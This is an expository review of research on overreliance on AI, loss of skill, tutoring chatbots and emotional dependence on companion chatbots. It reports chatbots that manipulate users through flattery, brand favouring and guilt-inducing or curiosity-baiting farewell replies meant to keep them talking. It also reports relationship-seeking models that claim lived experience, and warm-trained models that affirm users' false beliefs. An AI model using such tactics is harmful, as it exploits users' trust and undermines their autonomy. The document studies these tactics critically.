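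Forcing functions do not always reduce the influence of AI advice. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. On that description, the forcing functions made people neither usefully cautious nor better at telling good advice from bad. Part of the reason may be that nobody can check at the time of the decision whether a patient will later become violent, whereas a person can check a route through a maze by following it. Thinking more may then just give people more reasons to accept the AI's answer.

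Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who include Pattie Maes from the 1997 debate, ran an experiment on chatbots that steer people towards poor choices. In scripted parts of a conversation about a trip or a work presentation, a chatbot used tactics such as flattering the user or favouring a brand. A separate program, shown as an animated dog, monitored the conversation. When it detected these tactics, it warned some of the 150 participants, and it required some of those it warned to write a response. Other participants learned about the tactics beforehand.

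Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the program, 53.7% with a simple warning at the right moment, and 63.0% when they also had to write a response. The last figure did not differ significantly from either of the others. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect from requiring a written response, but it gives no reason to add a writing exercise to a timely warning.

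Most participants never marked a message as manipulative, even with the warnings. The 18-point drop may therefore reflect greater caution rather than better recognition of manipulation. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they do not show whether people also became less willing to follow good ones. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues with clearer evidence on discernment. People judged the logic of statements better when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it told them the reasons or gave no feedback.

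When people write with an AI, they can absorb its wording and structure without ever accepting an answer. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) gave 47 people two writing tasks about a short story by O. Henry, with an AI suggestion for at least one of them. Those who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts that resembled it more closely in wording and sentiment. The researchers then built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's suggestion.

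The editor is gentler than a forcing function because it doesn't block anything. In a follow-up with four students who thought aloud as they wrote, it seemed to make them more aware of how they reused the AI's text, but four people are too few to show a change in behaviour. The main experiment could not measure discernment because the researchers had checked that the AI suggestions contained no errors. Welzel and Vincent also point out that similarity is not always bad, since a writer may reuse a good suggestion on purpose. A similarity score shows how much of the AI's text she has reused, but she still has to judge whether the suggestions were good.

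### Friction for high stakes

Buçinca and colleagues expected many users to avoid systems with forcing functions if they could choose an easier one. The ratings in their experiment give only modest support for this, but the participants were doing a paid task that took about 15 minutes. In a tool used a hundred times a day, a 30-second wait would add up to 50 minutes, which is much harder to accept. However, Ibrahim and colleagues list frictionless interfaces among the causes of overreliance, because they can signal that oversight is unnecessary.

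Buçinca and colleagues therefore proposed using the most effective forcing functions in only a small fraction of cases, where a model predicts that they will substantially improve the decision. Limiting the waits to five a day would reduce the total delay to two and a half minutes, but choosing those five is difficult. If the system relies on its own uncertainty, it will miss errors it makes confidently, a weakness shared by the tools that coloured doubtful figures. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment or a change of drug dose, is often easier to recognise than a wrong answer.

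High stakes alone do not justify slowing users down, however. In the meal experiment, forcing users to think first prevented some errors but caused almost as many others. That trade-off may be acceptable for a drug dose if there is time to check it, but in an emergency the delay itself could harm the patient.

The cost-benefit account also implies that friction should help most when the person who clicks will not suffer from a mistake, such as an employee approving a decision about a customer. A user who will suffer from a mistake already has a reason to check, as the larger bonus in the maze study showed. None of these experiments tested whether friction helps more when someone else is harmed.

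Direct evidence from high-stakes work is thin and mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2013 study of security warnings in which briefly blocking a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. In the psychiatric study, where a wrong decision could be far more serious, making users think first did not help. A security warning can often point to something the user can check immediately, which is not possible with a prediction of future violence.

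## A chatbot that answers and a tutor that gives hints

The experiments on forcing functions measured how well people made decisions while they could see the AI's advice. Someone who relies on an AI every day may also stop learning how to do the task, and then she can't manage without the AI or check its work. Bainbridge worried about operators losing skills they already had, but most of the evidence on chatbots comes from people learning something new, so it mainly concerns skills they failed to acquire. A chatbot's design could affect how much they learn, because the chatbot can either answer a question outright or give only a hint.

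### Two chatbots in Turkish mathematics classes

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared these two designs in a study of nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with the same main figures.

In autumn 2023, about 50 classes each had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes alone or with one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

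The first chatbot, GPT Base, worked much like ChatGPT. The researchers told it to tutor the student but also to follow her instructions carefully, so it usually gave her the solution if she asked. The second, GPT Tutor, had the same chat window but asked students to show their work before it helped, gave as little information as possible at first, and never provided the full solution. The scores in this table are out of 100 and come from adding the estimated effects to the average for students without AI.

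| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28 | 42 (+48%) | 65 (+127%) |
| Exam without AI | 32 | 27 (−17%) | 32 (−1%) |

The 17% drop on the exam is about 5 points out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of about −30% to −3% for GPT Base and −9% to +7% for GPT Tutor. So the hints prevented most or all of the harm but did not clearly improve learning. Students using GPT Tutor scored 65 in practice but only 32 on very similar problems afterwards, no better than students who had practised without AI.

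Students did not notice this. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Students who feel they are learning have little reason to change how they use a chatbot, and asking users whether they are becoming dependent may be as uninformative as asking whether they trust the system.

### The teachers' solutions

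Besides the hints, the two chatbots differed in the information they were given. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with correct solutions to every problem, a list of common mistakes, and advice on how to respond to each mistake. For example, its notes on a question about parallel lines included the possibility that a student might give the slope as 2 instead of 2/3. GPT Base was given only the problem. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time.

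Bastani and colleagues estimated how the effect of GPT Base on a problem varied with its errors. Let L be the share of its answers to a problem that contained a logical error, and A the share with an arithmetic error. In points out of 100, the gain in practice was

gain = 36.2 − 44.8 × L − 49.2 × A

On average, L was 0.42 and A was 0.08, which gives a gain of 13.5 points, close to the 13.7 in the main analysis. On a problem that GPT Base always answered correctly, the gain would be 36.2 points, compared with 33.7 for GPT Tutor. Most of the gap between the 48% and the 127% therefore seems to come from the correct solutions rather than the hints.

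For the exam, the same calculation gives

change = −3.5 − 2.9 × L − 9.9 × A

or −5.5 points on average. About two thirds of the harm would remain even if GPT Base had made no errors in practice. That supports the researchers' explanation that students used it as a "crutch" and did not think through the problems. But the estimate of −3.5 has a standard error of 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance, and the problems that GPT Base got wrong also tended to be harder.

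Other evidence for the explanation is stronger. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Its arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as its logical errors. High-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch, so many students were probably copying its answers. Students sent GPT Tutor more messages, spent 13% more time with it, and increasingly asked it for help or tried out their own answers.

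Separating the effects of the two changes would require a third chatbot that had the teachers' solutions but no instruction to withhold them. Current models make far fewer mistakes in high-school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so an ordinary chatbot now resembles that third one. Students would probably do better with it during practice, but they would also have even less reason to work anything out themselves.

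### Advice based on a summary or on links

Knowledge of a subject like growing vegetables is harder to score than answers to mathematics problems. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, therefore assessed it through written advice. In most of the seven experiments, which had 10,462 participants in total, people researched a topic with either a language model or an ordinary web search, then wrote advice to a friend. The researchers measured how long the texts were, how many facts they contained and how similar they were to one another. They also asked participants how much they had learned and how much effort they had put in.

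*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments comparing the two ways of learning. In the first, 1,104 people used ChatGPT or Google to find out how to plant a vegetable garden. ChatGPT users might have written poorer advice simply because they saw less varied information, so in the second experiment, 1,979 people each typed one query and received the same material, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview for advice on a healthier lifestyle.

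Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time on the topic, felt they had learned less, and wrote shorter advice that was more like everyone else's. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 independent evaluators, who did not know how the writers had done their research, rated the advice based on AI summaries as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

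Adding source links did not solve the problem. In an experiment with about 800 people and a version of ChatGPT that supplied links, only about one in four opened any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. The ChatGPT users still reported shallower knowledge than people who had used Google. Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, explains that once people had a summary, they were not motivated to dig into the sources. Links did help people tell right answers from wrong ones in the Theta experiment, but a link can help someone catch an error without teaching her much about the subject.

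The evaluators' ratings are the most convincing part of this evidence, because they do not depend on what participants believed about their own learning. But advice is an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone who puts little effort into a task may write down less than she knows, and participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) also reports a direct test of knowledge in a small group, with average scores of 11.62 with ChatGPT and 12.86 with Google. The difference is in the same direction as the ratings, but it could easily be due to chance.

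Melumad still recommends language models for quick factual questions. For someone who wants to know how often to water tomatoes, saving ten minutes may well be worth learning less about gardening.

### Programmers learning a new library

At work, people often learn by doing a task they are also supposed to finish quickly. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

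The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). The paper gives this as 17%, although 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 people with AI finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which programmers need to find mistakes in AI-written code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how to debug. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes them as mostly junior. Those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

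Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
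| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The weighted average of these scores is about 51%, so people without AI must have averaged about two thirds. Those who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as people without AI. Only one score is well above the rest, and it comes from two people.

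The researchers did not assign these ways of working, so the table doesn't show whether asking better questions causes people to learn more. Curious or capable programmers may both ask about concepts and do well on quizzes. Still, the people who relied most on the assistant when something broke had the worst scores, which fits the idea that much of the learning comes from working through errors. If so, an assistant could help by explaining an error and leaving the user to fix it, but Shen and Tamkin did not test such a design.

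### Study modes in commercial chatbots

AI companies now offer tools similar to GPT Tutor. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) describes how it asks guiding questions matched to the student's goal and level instead of just answering. Google has a similar feature called Guided Learning, and Anthropic has one called Learning Mode. Study mode relies on special instructions to the model, as GPT Tutor did. But a general product does not come with a teacher's solution and list of common mistakes for every problem a student might bring.

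Early testers found the modes uneven. *TeachLM* (2025), which presents a competing educational model, describes dozens of informal conversations with all three products. The products sometimes gave away answers, missed what the student already knew and relied too much on multiple-choice questions. Furze (2025), in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, asked for help with the word "synecdoche" and got a string of questions and then a quiz, with no pause for him to reply. He also pointed out that a bored or frustrated student can switch back to ordinary chat. Students in the Turkish experiment could not do that because a teacher and a member of staff made sure they used only the assigned chatbot.

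OpenAI ran its own trial of study mode with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some studied with one of two versions of study mode, in sessions of about 40 minutes. The rest used Google, YouTube and other online resources, with AI summaries switched off. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports scores about 15% higher with study mode in microeconomics, but no distinguishable difference in neuroscience, where technical problems reduced some students' study time. These comparisons include everyone offered study mode, even those who hardly used it, so they may understate its effect on students who used it fully.

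No group in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the microeconomics result is evidence that study mode can be better than a web search, but not that its guiding questions helped or that other chatbots would have done worse. The Sierra Leone trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) has the same limitation, because it assigned 48 mathematics classes either to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue with standard teaching. The Turkish experiment remains the more useful comparison for deciding whether a chatbot should answer or give hints.

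Teaching students how to use an ordinary chatbot is another option. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an economics instructor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst describes teaching two sections of the same course for a semester with two colleagues. Students in one section received training and could use AI if they disclosed it, while students in the other could not use it. Particle.news' *AI in Class Changed How Students Learn, Not How They Score* reports that students with AI were more engaged and confident but did no better on supervised exams. The researchers had given AI to the afternoon section because it had historically scored lower, which could have hidden a benefit. Two sections are also too few to separate the effect of AI from other differences between them.

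Other research is more favourable. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 that on the whole found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge from using language models, but warns that the underlying studies vary widely in method. Whether students still had the AI during the test is especially important, since GPT Base raised scores by 48% when students had access to it and lowered them by 17% when they no longer did.

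### How long after use the tests took place

Dependence, as defined earlier, is a lasting loss, so a test on the same afternoon can provide only weak evidence of it. Most of these studies tested people almost immediately.

| Study | Use of AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Later in the same session |
| Melumad and Yun | One period of research | Advice written straight afterwards |
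| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Quiz straight afterwards |
| OpenAI | Sessions of about 40 minutes | The exam that followed |
| Amherst course | One semester | Supervised exams in the course |

Aigazine describes a randomised trial with a much longer delay, in which 120 undergraduates studied either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods and took a surprise test 45 days later. Here too, the ChatGPT group remembered less. This suggests that the immediate losses do not just disappear, but the trial tested only how well students retained one body of material. Students who learned less about a topic could perhaps catch up in a week if they had to.

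To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test people who could already do a task, let them use AI for months, and test them again without it, alongside a similar group that had kept practising unaided. None of these studies did so. Aviation offers a partial precedent. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots in 2013 to limit their use of autopilot to keep up their manual skills. Some findings about AI at work can be mistaken for a loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin cite research on consultants without technical training, who could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away. The researchers called this an "exoskeleton", among other terms. The consultants had not lost a skill, since they were no worse at data science than before they used AI.

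Dependence can also mean losing the wish to manage alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve unaided. People who had had access to the AI did worse and were less persistent. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as a sign of low motivation rather than low ability. But people may also skip problems because they are annoyed at suddenly losing a helpful tool, and the experiment was too short to show whether their persistence returned.

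Shen and Tamkin ran into the same reluctance by accident. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% did so in the second, despite a stricter warning. They may have only wanted to finish a paid task quickly. To get a group that worked without AI, the researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

A longer study is under way in Estonia, where OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford University are following nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. OpenAI plans to track persistence and motivation as well as recall. Much of that data will come from students' conversations with ChatGPT, which don't show how students work without it, so the exam scores and classroom observations that schools may add will be important.

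## Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

People can depend on a chatbot emotionally even if they lose no skill by using it. They may feel distress when it is unavailable, or stop wanting to take their problems to anybody else. Companionship apps such as Replika and Character.ai seem the most likely to cause this dependence.

A companion chatbot is a chat interface with a named persona, a distinct character and often a voice. It remembers earlier conversations, adopts a warm manner, may send the first message, and reacts when the user says goodbye. Designers can include or leave out each of these features, so it matters which ones cause dependence. Ordinary chatbots have some of them too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had turned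 to AI for company, social contact or emotional support within the previous year. Most of that group (68%) had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship.

### Voice and topic over four weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested how voice and conversation topic affect chatbot users. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot,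 and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use.

In the team's March 2025 version, people who used a voice chatbot at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. This advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. Compared with open-ended conversation, personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. Non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users, which is surprising if intimacy causes dependence. Perhaps people also come to depend on a chatbot when they consult it about every small practical decision.

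A revised version from October 2025 supersedes these results and reports no significant effect of mode or topic on any of the four outcomes. The patterns among heavy users were already weaker evidence than a fully randomized comparison would provide, because the researchers assigned mode and topic at random but participants chose how long to talk. Heavy users in one group may therefore have differed from those in another for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

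Time spent using the chatbot was more consistently associated with these outcomes. People who used it more were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use, whichever group they were in. But this does not establish that long conversations cause harm, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer because they have nobody else to talk to. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study only partly solves this problem, because a break-up in the second week could increase both loneliness and use. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether four weeks with one made people more or less lonely overall.

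### How strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues varied how "relationship-seeking" a chatbot was, using Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. The most relationship-seeking version joked, simulated emotions, claimed lived experience, gradually disclosed supposed facts about itself and showed interest in the user as a friend would.

To control the dose, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the team trained another such list that makes the replies more relationship-seeking when it is added to them. If h is the model's internal state and v is the steering vector, the altered state is

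h′ = h + λv

where λ (lambda) is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its warmest, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Users can often talk a chatbot out of a written instruction to be friendly, but they have less power over a change to its internal state. In a separate test with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed about equally coherent.

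In the main trial, the 2,028 adults talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, each at one of five doses. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the model could access their earlier conversations. The table gives differences in points on 100-point scales. The first column of figures compares all positive doses with all negative ones.

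| Outcome | Relationship-seeking vs relationship-avoiding | Emotional vs political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI for problems and advice | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
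| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

Appeal, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5 and were lower at the strongest dose of 1, perhaps because very effusive behaviour from a machine puts people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a dose of 0.28. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already partway to the dose with the greatest effect, and a company could reach it without building an extreme companion.

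Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. In this trial, relationship-seeking models were rated 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. A company that chose a chatbot's manner from ratings of single conversations would overestimate how much people would like the relationship-seeking version after a month.

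Wanting did not fade in the same way. Relationship-seeking models raised separation distress, measured as how sad people felt when conversations ended, by 6.0 points. This distress also rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all doses, and slightly faster at higher doses, even as people came to feel less understood. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some sadness at the end of a month-long routine is normal and may pass within days, but the trial did not follow participants afterwards to check.

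Kirk and colleagues then looked at how each person's ratings had changed. For 23.0% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They express the risk as a "number needed to harm", meaning how many people must be exposed for one more to be affected. The number was 23 for relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that the pattern appeared in about 25% of people with relationship-seeking models and 21% of those with relationship-avoiding ones. For relationship-seeking models combined with emotional topics, the number was 11, or roughly 27% compared with 18%. "Harm" is a strong word here, since the pattern includes anyone whose sadness at parting rose slightly while their liking fell slightly.

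Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that did not depend on ratings. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as among people in a parallel study who had talked to it only once. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate dose but also fairly common at the coldest one, so relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ significantly on average. A goodbye can reflect politeness as well as attachment. At the coldest dose, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

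Warmer models improved people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points more than colder ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. Warmth had no measurable benefit for emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the policy discussions helped and the emotional ones made no difference, but those people were in a separate study, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two.

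Memory mattered less than its prominence in companion products would suggest. Participants easily noticed whether the model could draw on past conversations (83.6 points compared with 33.0), and those whose model could do so saw it as slightly more of a friend, by 3.0 points. But memory had no effect on how appealing the model was or on people's psychosocial health. Warmth can also make a model seem personalised without memory. Among people whose model had no access to past conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version found it 13.2 points more personalised.

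The trial is the best evidence that a designer's choice can make people more attached to a chatbot. However, it did not separate warmth from persona, because the steering vector changed humour, simulated feelings and claims of lived experience together. A warm chatbot that never claims lived experience might have a different effect.

### Replika and a chatbot with no special persona

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared texting with Replika, a complete companion product, to playing word games. They randomly assigned 183 people to do one or the other for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. The games gave the control group a similar daily routine that involved language but no social partner.

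In a trial of 183 people, brief daily use of Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. This is reassuring, but a trial of that size could have missed a small average effect, or a large one in a few people. The researchers also paid participants to use the app, whereas ordinary users choose a companion and may talk to it for hours.

People who had a stronger desire for social connection at the start attributed more human qualities, such as consciousness and feelings, to Replika. People who attributed more of these qualities to it also reported that it had a larger impact on their dealings with friends and family. Loneliness did not predict how human-like people found the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano propose that a desire for connection leads people to see the chatbot as human-like, which then increases its influence on their relationships with other people.

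The measure of impact does not distinguish benefit from harm. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been to their social interactions and to their relationships, from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral, and the researchers averaged the distances from 4. Answers of 6 and 7 would therefore give the same score, 2.5, as answers of 2 and 1. A large impact can mean that Replika helped, for example by giving a shy person practice in conversation. The researchers also did not assign people to see Replika as human-like, so people who are generally more responsive to social experiences might score high on both human-likeness and impact. Some places legally require that users be reminded that a companion is not a person. If the proposed chain is right, these reminders would act on its middle link, how human-like the chatbot seems to users.

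A plain design may do little to prevent attachment in people who already use an AI companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with "Study Bot", a chatbot without the special features of a companion product. After each conversation, participants rated, among other things, how able it seemed to think and plan, how aware of them it seemed, and how attached to it they felt.

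At first, participants saw Study Bot quite differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. Participants' views of their own companions also strongly predicted their views of Study Bot. The chatbot's psychological impact was more closely associated with its apparent ability to act for itself, the user's feeling of a relationship with it, and the user's engagement than with other factors.

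This suggests that people can supply much of a companion's character themselves, even after only a few conversations. But everyone in the study already had a companion and may have brought habits and expectations from it. Without participants who had never used one, the study cannot show that a plain chatbot creates new attachments. About a quarter of participants also dropped out, and those who stayed may have liked Study Bot more than those who left. The results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, who found that separation distress generally rose over the month and that a warm manner added to it.

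### Replies that delay a goodbye

Companions can also affect how much control users have over a conversation. A companion that sends the first message can determine when a conversation starts, though none of these trials tested the effect of that feature. There is better evidence on how companions end conversations or fail to end them.

Users of companion apps often say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in over half of some of the longest ones. A farewell gives the app a chance to detect that a user is about to leave and try to keep them in the conversation.

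The researchers tested how six apps responded to a user saying goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, tried to make the user feel guilty, or ignored the farewell. The rates of manipulative replies were 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a mental wellness app.

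According to the paper's abstract, the apps used such tactics in 37% of 1,200 "real farewells". But a language model played the users, and the 37.4% average covers only the 1,000 conversations with the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. Flourish used none of the tactics, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without them. Some of the apps also let users create characters, so a possessive reply may come from how someone wrote a character rather than from a company's plan to keep people online.

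An experiment then tested whether the tactics work. In it, 1,161 American adults each chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could leave at once with a large button or stay for up to 10 more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
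|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 s | 0.2 |
| Promise of "one more thing" to say | 98 s | 3.6 |
| Description of grabbing the user by the arm | 63 s | 1.6 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 s | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 s | 1.0 |
| Plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 42 s | 0.9 |

All five manipulative messages kept people chatting longer than a polite goodbye did. The promise of one more thing worked best, producing about six times as much extra time. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they enjoyed the chat or felt guilty. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative message, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 42.8% replied politely. One person, whom the chatbot Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening.

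The delays averaged under two minutes, and a longer conversation is not the same as dependence. These participants had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt might work much better on somebody who has talked to the same character every night for a year. But the tactics may also drive some users away. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the language was coercive or needy.

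A second program might protect users by pointing out manipulation as it happens. In the AI Watchdog experiment, described earlier, a timely warning made people follow manipulative recommendations less often. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on practical tasks, with no companion that tried to keep people talking. They also describe SHIELD, which detects manipulative engagement by companions, but its developers tested it on artificial single messages and did not study how users respond.

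Recognising a tactic may not be enough to resist it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people flagged implied human feelings or experiences more often than any other tactic, but only 14.0% of the time. They followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with it. Most of the people who kept talking to Jessie knew they wanted to leave, so a warning would have added little. An app that ends the conversation after a farewell would have made it easier to go.

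### Relief for lonely users

Some of the people most attracted to companion chatbots may also have the most to gain from them. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports research finding that talking to the app can make people less lonely. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which conversations with an AI companion also relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In one part of that research, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

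These benefits don't necessarily contradict the weak results of the three- and four-week trials. Kirk and colleagues studied a cross-section of British adults, most of whom probably had little severe loneliness to relieve, so a benefit for a few might not show up in the average. They also mainly compared warmer chatbots with colder ones, which would show no difference if both kinds helped lonely people equally. The Replika trial did have a control group without a chatbot, but it didn't select people for loneliness either.

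Relief and dependence can also occur together. A conversation that makes an isolated person feel better gives them a reason to return, whether or not it makes them less isolated. That may still be worthwhile for someone with no one else to call, but it is less so for someone who would otherwise have called a friend. A trial would have to recruit lonely people, follow them for many months, and record who they stopped talking to as well as how they felt to tell these cases apart.

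### Warmth and unnoticed errors

A companion's warmth can affect both how many mistakes the model makes and how many of them the user catches. There is evidence for both effects, but it comes from separate experiments.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared five language models with versions further trained to sound warm. The warm versions made more errors across four kinds of task. When a user expressed feelings, they made about 19% more errors than the warmth training alone would predict. They did particularly badly when the user expressed an emotion together with a false belief. Companion chatbots often receive such messages, but standard accuracy tests mostly consist of plain questions, so these tests may understate how unreliable a warm model is in use.

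In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the warm chatbot's answers were rewritten versions of the neutral ones, so the content was the same. Warmth seemed to make users more willing to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. The earlier studies that the paper reviews had mixed results. In one, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse, and in another they forgave a human-like chatbot's errors more readily. A third found that warmth made chatbots seem less risky but did not make people more willing to accept them.

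When a warm chatbot makes more errors and its users accept a larger share of them, the two effects multiply. In an invented example, a neutral chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and a user accepts 60% of those, or 6 errors. A warm version gets 15 wrong and she accepts 80% of those, or 12 errors. An experiment on tone alone, like the one by Yazan and colleagues, would not measure the extra errors that a model trained to be warm makes, and a test of the models alone would not measure the user's greater willingness to agree. Voice could let still more errors through, since people in the experiments by Anderl and colleagues judged accuracy less well with a voice assistant than with static text.

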